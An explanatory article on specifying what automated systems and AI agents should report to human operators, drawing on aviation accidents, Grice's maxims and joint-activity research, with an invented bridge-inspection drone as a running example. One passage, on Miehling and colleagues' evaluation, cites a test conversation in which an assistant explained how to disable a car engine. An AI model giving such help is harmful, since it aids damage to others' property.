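# Specifying what automated systems should tell their human operators

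## Why operators need reports from automation

Many machines now work without direct human control. Autopilots hold airliners on course, driver-assistance systems steer and brake cars, and controllers keep chemical reactors at a set temperature. AI agents, which are systems built on a language model, use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Most of these systems still have an operator, the person who supervises an automated system and can intervene in what it does.

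An operator often cannot see the work itself. A pilot does not see fuel moving between tanks, and a plant engineer sits behind glass, away from the pumps. Operators therefore decide whether to step in based on what the system displays, sounds or writes. A communication specification is the document in which designers define those messages before they build the system. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued since at least the early 1980s that designers give these messages too little thought. Much of their evidence comes from aviation, where investigators document failures in detail.

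### An example and its vocabulary

Suppose a drone flies along a steel bridge and photographs the girders to check for cracks, while an operator follows the flight on a screen in a van on the river bank. The drone is hovering two metres from a girder when a crosswind picks up. The motors go from 45 to 70 per cent of full power to keep it in place, but the picture on the operator's screen doesn't change.

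A system's state is its current condition, including its health and how hard it is working to hold its target. The drone's motor power is part of its state. A mode is a setting that determines how the system responds to a given input or event. When the operator lets go of the joystick, the drone hovers in inspection mode but flies home in return mode. An intention report gives the system's goal and what it will do next, such as "north pier next, then landing". The term doesn't imply that the system has a mind. A confidence report gives a probability or grade of certainty that an output is correct or that an action will succeed. For example, the software might label a dark line on a girder "crack, 80 per cent". The drone's limits are the edges of its operating envelope, the range of conditions its designers built it for. One limit is a wind speed of 12 metres per second.

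All these messages support the operator's situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The operator in the van sees a steady picture, but without the power figure she cannot understand that the drone has little thrust in reserve or anticipate that a stronger gust will push it into the girder.

### Norman's argument and his three cases

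*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989; published 1990) is a classic statement of the case for such reports. In it, Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave a different answer to a complaint that was common in high-risk industries. The complaint was that automation had gone too far, taking people out of the control loop and leading to accidents. In that loop, someone compares a system's actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference.

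Norman agreed that operators had problems with automation, but he blamed missing feedback. When equipment works well under normal conditions but gives operators no continuous feedback on what it is doing, they can be unprepared when conditions exceed its abilities. He thought the automation of his time had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over the work, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

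Norman's first case is a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. At 41,000 feet over the Pacific, the outer right engine lost power, and the uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated until it could do no more. By then, Norman wrote, the crew did not have enough time to find the cause and act. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the captain regained control. It was badly damaged, and two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

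Norman counts this crew among those who were unaware of the developing problem, but the official investigation does not fully support this. In the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the flight engineer notices the engine trouble, tells the captain and tries to restart the engine. The crew missed the control wheel's movement. This autopilot could correct only with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, not with the rudder, so it turned the wheel further and further to the left. The wheel was at about 7 degrees just before the engine flamed out and at about 20 degrees half a minute later. It then reached 22.9 degrees, the autopilot's limit, and stayed near there for a little over a minute while the aircraft rolled slowly to the right. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the bank had reached 64 degrees.

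The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his flight instruments. His training called for him to trim the rudder and disconnect the autopilot, and he did neither in time. But the investigators also found that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". This finding supports a narrower point than the one in Norman's summary, because the missing message was about how hard the autopilot was working, not about the engine. Nobody can say whether the captain would have noticed another message, since he had fixed his eyes on the airspeed indicator and overlooked the attitude display beside it.

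Norman chose the second case because it involved no automation. In June 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed into woods on its approach to Hyannis, Massachusetts. The first officer made his callouts, including one that the aircraft was below the glidepath. The captain, who was president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, did not answer. He hardly ever answered callouts, and he often flew low, so his silence gave the first officer little reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

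The captain died in the crash. Norman describes him as incapacitated, possibly already dead from a heart attack. The safety board's investigators, however, believed that his physical condition had seriously impaired him but could not establish this conclusively, according to the finding reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Norman also cites an earlier United Airlines simulator study in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

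The fuel leak, his third case, comes from a voluntary report that a captain filed with a NASA safety database in 1987. A three-engined airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2, but the gauge for tank 3 was falling. He mentioned this without knowing the cause. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming off one wing, and the load was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance, and the crew's only signal of this was the position of the wheel.

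The same pattern appears in newer aircraft. TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) reports that a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed into the Java Sea in January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. According to the investigators' analysis in AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* (2022), the right thrust lever had stuck, so the automatic throttle kept pulling the left one further back. The autopilot was steering the aircraft into a right turn, but the uneven thrust eventually rolled it to the left. Both levers were in front of the pilots. Flight data showed that the levers had split on seven earlier occasions, and no pilot had noticed until some other indication appeared. The investigators also faulted the maintenance, the crew's monitoring and a protective device that acted too late, so poor feedback doesn't fully explain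 the crash.

### Why designers leave the feedback out

To isolate what was missing, Norman proposed two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control to an autopilot, and in the other, to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both are automation, because someone or something else is flying. If an engine slowly loses power or a tank leaks, the autopilot compensates and the crew notices only by chance. Norman expects that the first officer would soon remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and that the captain would start looking for the reason.

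The fuel leak lends this some support, because a crew member's puzzled remark started the search. Norman also cites work by his colleague Edwin Hutchins on navigation teams, whose constant talk keeps everyone informed and helps to catch errors. Still, the comparison assumes a good first officer. Human pilots can also fail to report, as the captain at Hyannis did when he was at the controls and told his colleague nothing. Norman planned a formal experiment on the two situations, but his 1989 report offers only the intuition and the cases.

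He explains that designers omit feedback because the automation works without it. A designer asked to build a device that holds an aircraft level can finish the job without showing the crew how much correction the device is applying. Likewise, the bridge drone's position controller performs equally well whether or not the power figure reaches the van, so no test of its hovering would reveal the omission. This would do no harm if the equipment never failed and could handle every situation, but then it wouldn't need an operator. Anyone who keeps an operator in the system accepts that the unexpected will happen, and should therefore require the feedback explicitly.

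Those unexpected moments are also the hardest. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave people with the tasks that nobody could think how to automate. The main one is taking over when something has gone wrong. This requires more skill than usual, from a person whose skill has faded through lack of use. It also requires an up-to-date understanding of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, and a sudden takeover leaves no time for that. Operators can't solve this by watching harder, because vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Bainbridge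 had also already described the mechanism in Norman's aircraft cases, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting against it until the trend is beyond control. She wanted the automatic equipment to watch for unusual movements in the variables it controls.

### What nobody knew how to do

Norman had serious reservations about his own remedy. In all three of his cases, the information was available, but no person or device drew attention to it. The autopilots turned the pilots' control wheels in full view, and at Hyannis the instruments showed a steep, fast descent. Norman also took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator of a Boeing 727. The second officer had read the report of the original incident but still missed the position of the wheel. One informal session proves little, but it counts against the idea that designers can meet their duty to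 inform operators just by putting a quantity somewhere in view.

Norman discussed how to bring this information to people's attention, but wrote that "we do not yet know how to do it". He considered alarms that sound at a single fixed threshold a prime example of what to avoid. He wanted continual but unobtrusive feedback, closer to the informal talk of an experienced crew. Attempts at this tended either to give too little information or to be as irritating as a nagging back-seat driver. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem in general. He conceded that any competent programmer could write a monitor for growing wheel correction or unexplained fuel loss, but the next anomaly would involve a different system, and the equipment would have to reason about the implications of its own settings to catch it.

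Norman still held most of these views 25 years later. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), he told an audience of car engineers that the most critical message is that the automation is nearing the limits of its ability, and warned that too many signals are worse than too few.

Regulators have since added the monitor to their guidance for the hazard that caught the 747. The US Department of Transportation (2013) recommends alerting crews to conditions that could demand exceptional skill once the autopilot disengages, such as a badly out-of-trim aircraft. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, includes the phrase "bark before bite" in its heading for alerts about such sudden transitions.

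### What a specification contains

Such guidance identifies a condition that requires an alert, but anyone who has to build or judge the message needs more detail. A usable specification defines each message's content, trigger, timing and form, and includes a test for it. The following example entry, for the drone in the crosswind, uses invented values.

| Part | What it settles | Entry for the drone (invented) |
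|---|---|---|
| Content | The facts the operator receives | Motor power now, power five minutes ago, and the maximum |
| Trigger | The condition that sends the message | Power above 65 per cent for ten seconds during a hover |
| Timing | How fast the message appears and how long it leaves the operator to act | On screen within one second, and at least 30 seconds before power reaches its maximum in a steadily rising wind |
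| Form | Channel, wording and prominence | One line of text beside the camera picture and a short vibration in the joystick |
| Test | The observation that would count as success | Of 20 operators busy with an inspection in a simulator, at least 18 move the drone clear before power reaches 90 per cent |

The content includes the earlier power figure because a single reading of 70 per cent cannot show a trend, and in every autopilot case the trend was the warning. The specification should also give a number for timing. On the 747, a message at 20 degrees of wheel would have come about 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. A message at the 22.9-degree limit would have come about 67 seconds before, when the aircraft was about to begin its roll.

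Designers are most likely to skip the last row, or to fill it with a check that the message appears on the screen. The control wheel in the 727 would pass that check. It moved as it should in front of a crew of three, but they were busy with other things and did not see it. So the test has to measure what operators do, and keep them busy with their ordinary work while the wind rises.

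## Grice's maxims as a checklist for machine messages

The test in the drone's specification needs a simulator and 20 operators. To catch bad messages on paper before that test, a designer needs a standard that a message can fail. Grice's maxims, from the philosophy of language, are one candidate.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle: each contribution should be what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He divided this into four groups of maxims. Quantity means giving as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Quality means not saying what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Relation means staying relevant. Manner means avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, and being brief and orderly.

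Grice proposed his maxims to explain implicature, not as rules for better communication. Implicature is what a hearer infers beyond the words themselves by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Suppose the drone's operator asks a colleague whether there is time to photograph the south pier, and he answers, "The battery's at 15 per cent." He hasn't said no, but she assumes that his answer is relevant, so she takes it as a no.

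Operators draw inferences of this kind from machines too, whether or not a machine can mean anything by a message. The line "wind limit 12 metres per second" is true even on a calm day, but if it suddenly appears on an operator's screen, she will wonder why it has appeared now and probably conclude that the wind is close to the limit.

### Four ways to fail a message

*Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy et al., 2024) notes that some critics have called the maxims too vague to be useful. A tester has nothing to measure in an instruction like "Be relevant," so the table below turns each maxim into a condition for rejecting a message. The drone messages and their values are invented.

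| Maxim | The message fails if | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The operator lacks a fact she needs to choose her next action, or could lose a fact and choose just as well | "Motor power 70% of maximum, up from 45% five minutes ago" | "Motor power elevated" |
| Quality | The flight log contradicts it, or no working sensor supports it | "Wind speed unknown: sensor blocked" | "Wind 4 m/s", from a blocked sensor |
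| Relation | It has no bearing on a decision she faces at that moment | "Gusts 11 m/s, limit 12", during a hover beside a girder | "Photo storage 60% full", during the same hover |
| Manner | Two operators give it different meanings, or either has to read it twice | "Return mode: flying home now" | "MODE 3 ACT" |

A tester can check quality at a desk, using the log and a list of sensor faults. Checking manner requires people to read the messages. Checking quantity and relation requires a description of the situation, because the same message can pass at one moment and fail at another. For example, the line about photo storage would be useful when the operator is deciding whether to start another span. A test therefore needs to pair each message with a situation.

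### The audit of Air France 447

Eriksson and Stanton's *When communication breaks down or what was that?* (2015) applies the maxims to a real aviation accident. The researchers were interested in cars that drive themselves on motorways and hand control back to the driver when they reach their limits. They later described the system they wanted as a "chatty co-driver". They used an example from aviation because few such cars existed in 2015 and nobody had investigated their accidents in detail.

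On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The aircraft crashed less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Eriksson and Stanton concentrated on the first 13 seconds after the disconnection and marked which maxims the aircraft's messages broke.

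Their account can be checked against the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents. They drew on the same investigation, so the comparison tests how they read the events but doesn't provide independent evidence of what happened.

When the autopilot disconnected, an alarm that sounds like a cavalry charge alerted the crew, but nothing on the displays gave the reason. Eriksson and Stanton count this as a breach of the maxim of quantity, since the pilots lacked the information they needed to assess the situation. The BEA confirms that no message identified the cause, and adds that the flight control computers had rejected the airspeed readings using a monitoring function designed to detect several blocked probes. The computers therefore had a usable clue to the cause, but the displays showed the crew only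 the consequences of the rejection.

The missing message might not have been enough, though. Both pilots remarked on the loss of speed information about ten seconds after the disconnection. According to the BEA, they failed to connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which they had practised in a simulator, but with different symptoms. A better message would have named the procedure as well as the fault.

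The screen that lists faults and actions showed a speed that the crew should not exceed. Eriksson and Stanton write that this message breached three maxims, because there was no evidence of a risk of flying too fast (quality), the message was irrelevant to the problem (relation), and it was ambiguous (manner). The BEA also thought that showing a maximum speed but no minimum might lead a crew to suppose that overspeed was the main danger and to raise the nose. Well into the stall, the pilot flying said he had the impression that they "have speed" and pulled the thrust back to idle. The investigators give the message as one of several possible reasons, which also include the noise of the air and what pilots learn about overspeed in training.

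The claim that the message broke the maxim of quality is doubtful. The speed on the screen was a real limit, so the message was literally true, but it invited a false inference, as did the wind limit on the drone's screen. A tester who only compared the message with the flight log would have passed it.

**The flight law changes.** On an Airbus, a flight law is the rule computers use to turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. It is a mode, because the same sidestick movement has different effects under different laws. Normal law keeps the aircraft out of a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the speed readings fell, the aircraft switched to alternate law, which lacks that protection and only warns of a stall. The display showed the new law but not what it meant. Eriksson and Stanton judge that the display satisfied the maxims of relation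 and quality but violated those of quantity and manner.

That judgement seems fair, but their claim that the pilots did not notice the change is wrong. According to the BEA's record, the pilot monitoring the instruments said "alternate law protections" eleven seconds after the disconnection. The investigators think that his colleague may not have grasped what this implied, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

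**The stall warning stops.** Five seconds after the disconnection, a synthetic voice called out "Stall". The pilot flying had raised the nose, which increased the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. Eriksson and Stanton accept that the warning was at first brief, clear and relevant, although one pilot responded, "What is that?" It stopped after about three seconds, while the nose-up input continued. They judge that this broke all four maxims, because it withheld information the crew needed and indicated that the danger had passed.

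This happened because the software treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switches the stall warning off when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. According to the BEA, the designers wanted to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow for a valid measurement. But with blocked probes, the measured speed could fall below 60 knots while the aircraft was flying much faster.

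The worst effect of this rule came after the 13 seconds. The warning returned and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid again. By that time the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, it appears, he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. The BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover the aircraft. Even so, designers should closely examine any alarm that starts when the operator does the right thing and stops when he does the wrong one. The magazine Flying reports that the investigators recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

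### How far to trust the coding

Eriksson and Stanton knew how the flight ended and what had caused the false readings, which made it easy to see which message was irrelevant and which fact was missing. A designer in the 1990s would have found this much harder, because the maximum-speed message had a sensible purpose. Eriksson and Stanton also don't report having a second person code the events independently, so we can't tell how often two coders would agree.

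*Authority, Emotion, and Communication Breakdown* (Cherry, 2025) uses the transcript of the same cockpit recording to examine how authority and the control of emotion failed between the pilots. The two readings are compatible, but an analyst who looks only for broken maxims may give communication faults too much weight in explaining the crash.

The categories also overlap. If stopping one warning breaks all four maxims, the designer learns from the labels only that something was wrong. Eriksson and Stanton propose keeping the warning on until the angle of attack is back within limits, a simple repair they could have reached without the labels.

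More seriously, the maxims conflict. An operator needs enough information, but the message should be brief, and both demands become more urgent in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton recommend, among other things, that the cockpit display the angle of attack from the start of a stall warning until a pilot cancels it. That is a reasonable response to a breach of the maxim of quantity, but the BEA describes a crew who already had too much to take in. The fault screen had room for seven lines, and its messages changed so quickly that reading them took time and attention away from flying. Another warning tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the start of the long stall warning. Even if each message passed a test on its own, the messages together could still fail.

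Grice treated truthfulness as special because the other maxims presuppose it, but he gave no rule for ranking the rest. A designer has to settle each conflict between them using evidence about operators, or at least by deciding explicitly which fact operators need first.

The audit can still direct a designer's attention before an accident. She picks one failure and writes down, second by second, what the system has detected and what the operator sees and hears, including anything that disappears. In an invented example, the drone's wind sensor jams at second 0, and the screen continues to show 4 metres per second. At second 3 the software detects the fault and leaves inspection mode, and the words "manual hold" appear. At second 6 the wind reading goes blank.

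Checked against the four conditions, this sequence has three problems. The screen shows a false wind speed for six seconds, three of them after the software has detected the fault. It shows the name of a new mode but not what the joystick will now do. The operator could also mistake the blank for calm air. These problems don't prove that an operator would make a mistake, but the designer can change them or include them in the simulator test before anyone flies the drone.

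### Principles from a ticket-booking system

Two decades before the audit, a group at Roskilde University in Denmark had tried to derive rules for machine messages from evidence. *Grice Incorporated* (Dybkjær, Bernsen and Dybkjær, 1996) describes a computer system that took spoken flight bookings by asking customers questions. The system couldn't cope if an unclear message led a customer to ask a question in return, so the designers had a strong practical reason to prevent misunderstandings.

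They began with a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a person plays the part of a machine that doesn't exist yet. Over seven rounds they recorded 125 dialogues with 24 people. They drew the planned conversation as a graph, with the system's phrases at the nodes and the expected answers along the edges, and plotted each recorded dialogue on it. They looked for the cause wherever a customer left the graph. They analysed 120 examples of trouble as failures of cooperation by the system and formulated 14 principles from them.

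They compared their list with Grice's maxims only after drawing it up. Four of their principles restated his maxims less precisely, so they adopted his wording. They also added his maxims on truth and evidence, which their list had not covered. They explain that no one sets out to design a booking system that gives customers false information, so the problem was unlikely to show up in design work. After the user test, the combined list had 13 general principles, nine of them Grice's, and 11 specific ones that apply the general principles to particular cases.

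Their additions cover three matters that Grice left out:

- **Unequal partners.** A machine isn't a normal partner in conversation, so it should make clear what it can and cannot do and how to use it. The drone might display "cannot measure gusts behind the girder".
- **Background knowledge.** Messages should allow for what users already know, for differences between novices and experts, and for mistaken conclusions that users draw from similar tasks. An operator who has flown another model may expect the drone to hover when she lets go of the joystick in return mode.
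- **Repair.** When the system fails to understand, or gets ambiguous or inconsistent input, it should start a clarification. If the operator enters "next pier" between two piers, the drone should ask which one.

The second of these describes the flight-law problem on Air France 447 better than "not enough information" does. The display would have needed to correct a belief that pilots carried over from normal law, that the aircraft protects itself from a stall. A designer can write that message only after finding out what operators believe.

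The group then tested the principles on new material. Twelve outside users held 57 dialogues with the finished system, in which only the speech recognition was still simulated. The researchers found 86 problems and attributed almost all of them to breaches of the existing principles. They had to add only two principles, on inconsistent and ambiguous input.

This is better evidence than the audit of a single crash, because the researchers wrote most of the list before they saw the new dialogues. But the same team built the system, wrote the principles and classified the problems, and a principle as broad as "be as informative as required" will fit many problems after the fact.

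An example from Dybkjær and colleagues shows that a single message can break more than one maxim. A customer who had asked for a discount wanted to leave at 7:20, and the system replied that there was no departure at that time. There was one, but without a discount. They classify the reply as insufficiently informative and add that the system should have asked whether the discount or the time mattered more. The reply was also false. They had expected designers to make sure messages were true without being prompted, yet the maxim against saying what is false appears in their list of principles that the system broke. The drone's designer should keep the row for that maxim in her table even if it looks too obvious to need a test.

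### Maxims for language models

The Roskilde designers could inspect every phrase their system would use. The developer of an AI agent can't, because a language model composes its reports as it runs. The developer can instead write the maxims into the model's instructions or training, then have people or another model check what it produces.

In 2024, Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research proposed six maxims for conversations between people and AI. They kept Grice's four, with more detailed wording, and added benevolence and transparency. Benevolence means doing no harm and not going along with harmful requests. Transparency means that the speaker makes clear the limits of its knowledge, which actions it can perform, and which subjects it is unwilling to discuss. The first two parts of transparency are close to what the Roskilde group had proposed for unequal partners.

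Miehling and colleagues also divided quality into truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts, and honesty, which is agreement with what the speaker knows. A tester can check truthfulness from the outside, but generally needs some estimate of the model's internal state to check honesty. They left honesty out of their experiment because it was too complex to evaluate.

In that experiment, they had three open models judge 1,000 conversations against the maxims, and compared the judgements with human labels for 50 of them. The models mixed up the maxims. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to disable a car engine, and the assistant explained. The reply was harmful but clearly on topic. Llama 3 70B, the largest Llama model tested, marked it as off topic on the grounds that an assistant should not help to damage a car. Miehling and colleagues attribute such errors to training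 that heavily weights harmlessness. These models are now old and newer ones may do better, but anyone who uses a model to screen an agent's reports should check it against human labels for each maxim separately, since an overall score would hide this kind of error.

Miehling and colleagues offer the six maxims as dimensions for analyzing conversation. They don't claim that a good conversation satisfies every maxim, and they advise against treating the maxims as explicit design goals, partly because their importance changes with the context. They also acknowledge that their idea of good conversation is a Western one.

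More recent work tests the models' grasp of the maxims. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) presents a test of 2,250 short dialogues for small language models, covering both halves of quantity as well as quality, relation and politeness. Each dialogue has a question and two answers, one of which breaks a maxim, and a model scores a point if it assigns a higher probability to the answer that doesn't. This measures whether a model favors a cooperative answer when given one. An agent that reports on its own work has a harder task, because it must first figure out which facts its operator lacks.

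*Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It studies language-model agents with unequal knowledge as they work toward a shared goal, and looks for accidental breaches of the maxims, such as leaving out important information. The agents failed as both speakers and listeners, although listeners could sometimes recover when a speaker broke certain maxims. The paper makes no specific claims about people who work with models, so it remains to be tested whether a human operator would notice a missing fact and ask for it in time.

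## Duties of a machine that works jointly with people

An operator can ask for a missing fact only if she knows that it is missing. Suppose the bridge drone's memory card fails halfway along the second span. The drone stops saving photographs, but it keeps to its route and the live picture continues, so the operator sees nothing unusual. Every message on her screen may still be true, relevant and clear, so a tester who checks messages one at a time would not notice that a warning is missing. To catch the omission, a designer needs principles for how the drone should behave over the whole job.

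### Joint activity and the Basic Compact

Herbert Clark, a psychologist who studies language, analysed conversation as a joint activity, in which people keep adjusting their actions to one another's. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues extended his analysis to relay races, road traffic and football coaching, and then to automation, in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004).

In their account, an activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. An operator who launches the drone and collects a folder of photographs an hour later is therefore not working jointly with it, and a good final report may be all she needs. The duties below matter when she redirects the flight because of what she sees, which in turn depends on where the drone goes.

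Joint work between people and machines has three requirements. Each party must be able to predict roughly what the other will do. They need common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share and rely on to interpret each other. Each must also be able to redirect the other when conditions change.

Klein and colleagues add a commitment to keep all this going, which they call the Basic Compact. They explain it with a two-car example simplified from a 1991 article by Cohen and Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and lives in the same direction, so Bob could follow her. But if she doesn't know that he is behind her, she may weave through traffic and lose him. Once she agrees to lead, she drives more slowly and avoids a shorter route that would be hard to follow.

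Suppose a friend arranges the convoy, and Bob isn't sure whether Alice agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and leave, while she circles back to look for him. If he takes a wrong turn, she may decide he now knows the way and drive home. Each driver has to guess why the other is acting that way, and the behaviour has more than one possible explanation. Under the compact, each must tell the other before dropping out, so they don't have to guess.

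When the drone swings wide of a girder, its operator likewise cannot tell whether it is avoiding a cable or has lost track of its position.

The parties to the compact must also put some of their own short-term goals aside, acknowledge each other's signals, show how they have understood them, and repair common ground when they notice they have lost it. They must keep renewing the agreement as they work. A party can also partly withdraw. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on his hazard lights to warn others that he is driving less predictably than usual. A drone that has lost its satellite signal but can still fly could similarly send "holding position by camera only: may drift 1 metre" (an invented message, like all the drone's messages here).

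### How common ground fails

Common ground is what the parties knew at the start, what has happened since, and what they can see now. It lets them communicate briefly. In one operation that Klein and colleagues describe, a senior anaesthetist returned to the room and remarked on the fast heart rate on the monitors. The junior replied only that it was better than a slow one. From this, the senior understood that the rate had first dropped and that the treatment had then raised it too far.

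How clear a message is depends on what the operator already knows, which complicates the test for Grice's maxim of manner. "Resuming at the gap" may be clear to an operator who saw the drone skip a girder but meaningless to one who has just started her shift.

Klein and colleagues repeatedly found one kind of breakdown, in which one person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't realize he should know it, so he doesn't ask, and the first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation.

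A flight simulation shows how this happens. Researchers gave airline crews a fuel leak in one wing, as in Norman's third case. One crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a leaking wing would get lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. When they watched the recording afterwards, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling badly. He had been too busy holding it level to follow the discussion, and he had assumed the others knew about the leak. He had said he had no trouble because he was managing to hold the aircraft level.

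The first officer's answer was honest, brief and relevant, but it left out the fact the captain needed. He could have recognized that need only if he had known why the captain was asking. The incident also counts against Norman's thought experiment, in which a first officer who has to keep correcting the aircraft soon says so. Here the first officer, much like an autopilot, compensated without telling the captain.

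Machines can take part in the same breakdown, as when pilots assumed that cockpit software had kept altitude limits it had in fact deleted.

### What counts as an acknowledgement

Clark's "joint action ladder" helps show where such exchanges go wrong. For a message to work, the receiver has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Evidence for a later step is also evidence for the earlier ones. If the operator moves the drone away from the girder after a gust warning, she has probably read the warning. But evidence for an earlier step doesn't establish the later ones. The warning can appear on her screen without her reading it, and she can press "OK" without understanding it.

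During an army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander saw the display but couldn't tell whether one of his staff officers had noticed the change, so he radioed the officer. The shared display had removed the feedback that a direct message would have produced. The drone's designer should therefore decide, for each important message, which operator action will count as a sign that the operator has received it.

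The operator needs acknowledgements too. If she enters "photograph girder 7 again", the reply "command received" confirms only that the command arrived. The reply "Girder 7, north face, starting now" also shows how the software interpreted the command, so she can correct it if she meant the south face.

Klein and colleagues doubted that reading messages back would help much in general. In their example, Klein asked an assistant to send a colleague "the presentation", and she sent the slides without the handouts. She would have reported exactly what she was sending only if she had been unsure, and then she would have asked instead. They thought that explaining the purpose of the request would have worked better. The objection that people read back only when unsure is weaker for a machine, because a designer can make it read back every command, even when nothing is in doubt. But an operator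 who sees many correct read-backs may stop reading them, so it is still worth letting the operator state a purpose, such as "checking for rust".

### Entry, body and exit

According to Clark, people coordinate one phase at a time, and each phase has an entry, a body and an exit. For the drone, a phase might be inspecting one span.

At the entry, the two sides establish what the task is and that both are ready. The drone reports which span it will photograph, from which end, and what would make it stop. The operator confirms that she has the controls and is watching. Bob and Alice had no such direct agreement in the convoy.

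During the main phase of the joint work, each side reports what the other can't see. For example, a drone reports that it skipped a girder or that its motor power is rising. Its operator enters a changed priority, or marks herself as busy when she has to take a phone call.

Exiting a phase is harder because both sides need evidence that it is over. People want such evidence even from a lift, where they expect a light to come on when they press the button. The message "Span 2 complete: 212 of 212 photographs saved" supplies that evidence and would have exposed the failed memory card. The operator then accepts the result or sends the drone back. Klein and colleagues complained that software agents did not always report when they had finished or abandoned a task.

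A phase of joint work often ends with a handover, when common ground is easily lost. On a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, an airline dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead. He arranged a new route with the captain and the first air traffic control centre, then turned to the roughly 30 other aircraft in his charge. The next centre put the flight back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers there knew about the storms, and nobody told the dispatcher. Trapped south of the weather, the aircraft circled until it ran low on fuel, then flew through the storms to land.

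Everyone involved had spoken to someone, but nobody passed on the reason for the new route when handing over the aircraft. If a second operator takes over the drone at noon and sees only "north pier skipped", she may send it straight back. She is less likely to do so if the entry includes the reason, as in "North pier skipped at 10:40: gusts above limit behind the pier". How early a handover must begin depends on how long the new operator needs to understand the situation.

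**Withdrawal.** A machine should tell its operators when it stops doing its job, because there may be no other visible change. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), a set of guidelines for cockpit designers, Charles Billings of NASA warned that some automatic controls fail passively, so an aircraft that was flying steadily carries on for a while. He wanted designers to rule out silent failure and any situation in which nobody is in charge. This is why an autopilot normally signals that it has disconnected with both a light and a sound. On Air France 447 the alarm met this duty, but the displays did not show why the autopilot had disconnected.

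A drone that loses its radio link can't report the loss, so the operator's equipment must do it. The operator's screen should show "no contact for 3 seconds" rather than the last good picture.

### Informing the operator, and being informed

Billings based his guidelines on accidents and incident reports, long before Klein and colleagues wrote about the compact. He argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. To command, they must be involved in the operation, and to be involved, they must be informed. He added that too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little.

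Another of Billings's principles is that each part of the system must have information about the others' intent. A pilot needs to know what an autopilot is set to do in order to monitor it properly, and a monitoring device needs information about the pilot's intentions to recognise his mistakes. The flight plan supplies much of this information in normal flight but becomes unreliable in emergencies. Billings cites a study of incident reports in which the handling of an emergency led to a second problem in about a third of cases, usually for other aircraft. He thought better communication of intent would probably have prevented some of these problems, but admitted that the data couldn't prove it.

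The FAA's design standard *Automation*, which draws on Billings's later work, calls for enough information to keep users aware of a system's mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation. The list is useful, but someone still has to decide how much information is "sufficient" for a particular operator.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the designer's task to giving the system two properties, observability and directability. Observability is how well an operator can see what the system is doing and what it will do next. Directability is how readily the operator can redirect it. For example, if an operator can see a drone drifting towards a girder but has to search three menus for the stop command, the drone is observable but not readily directable.

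They also argue that many systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that report too little. If they are right, a good safety record is weak evidence that a machine's reports are good.

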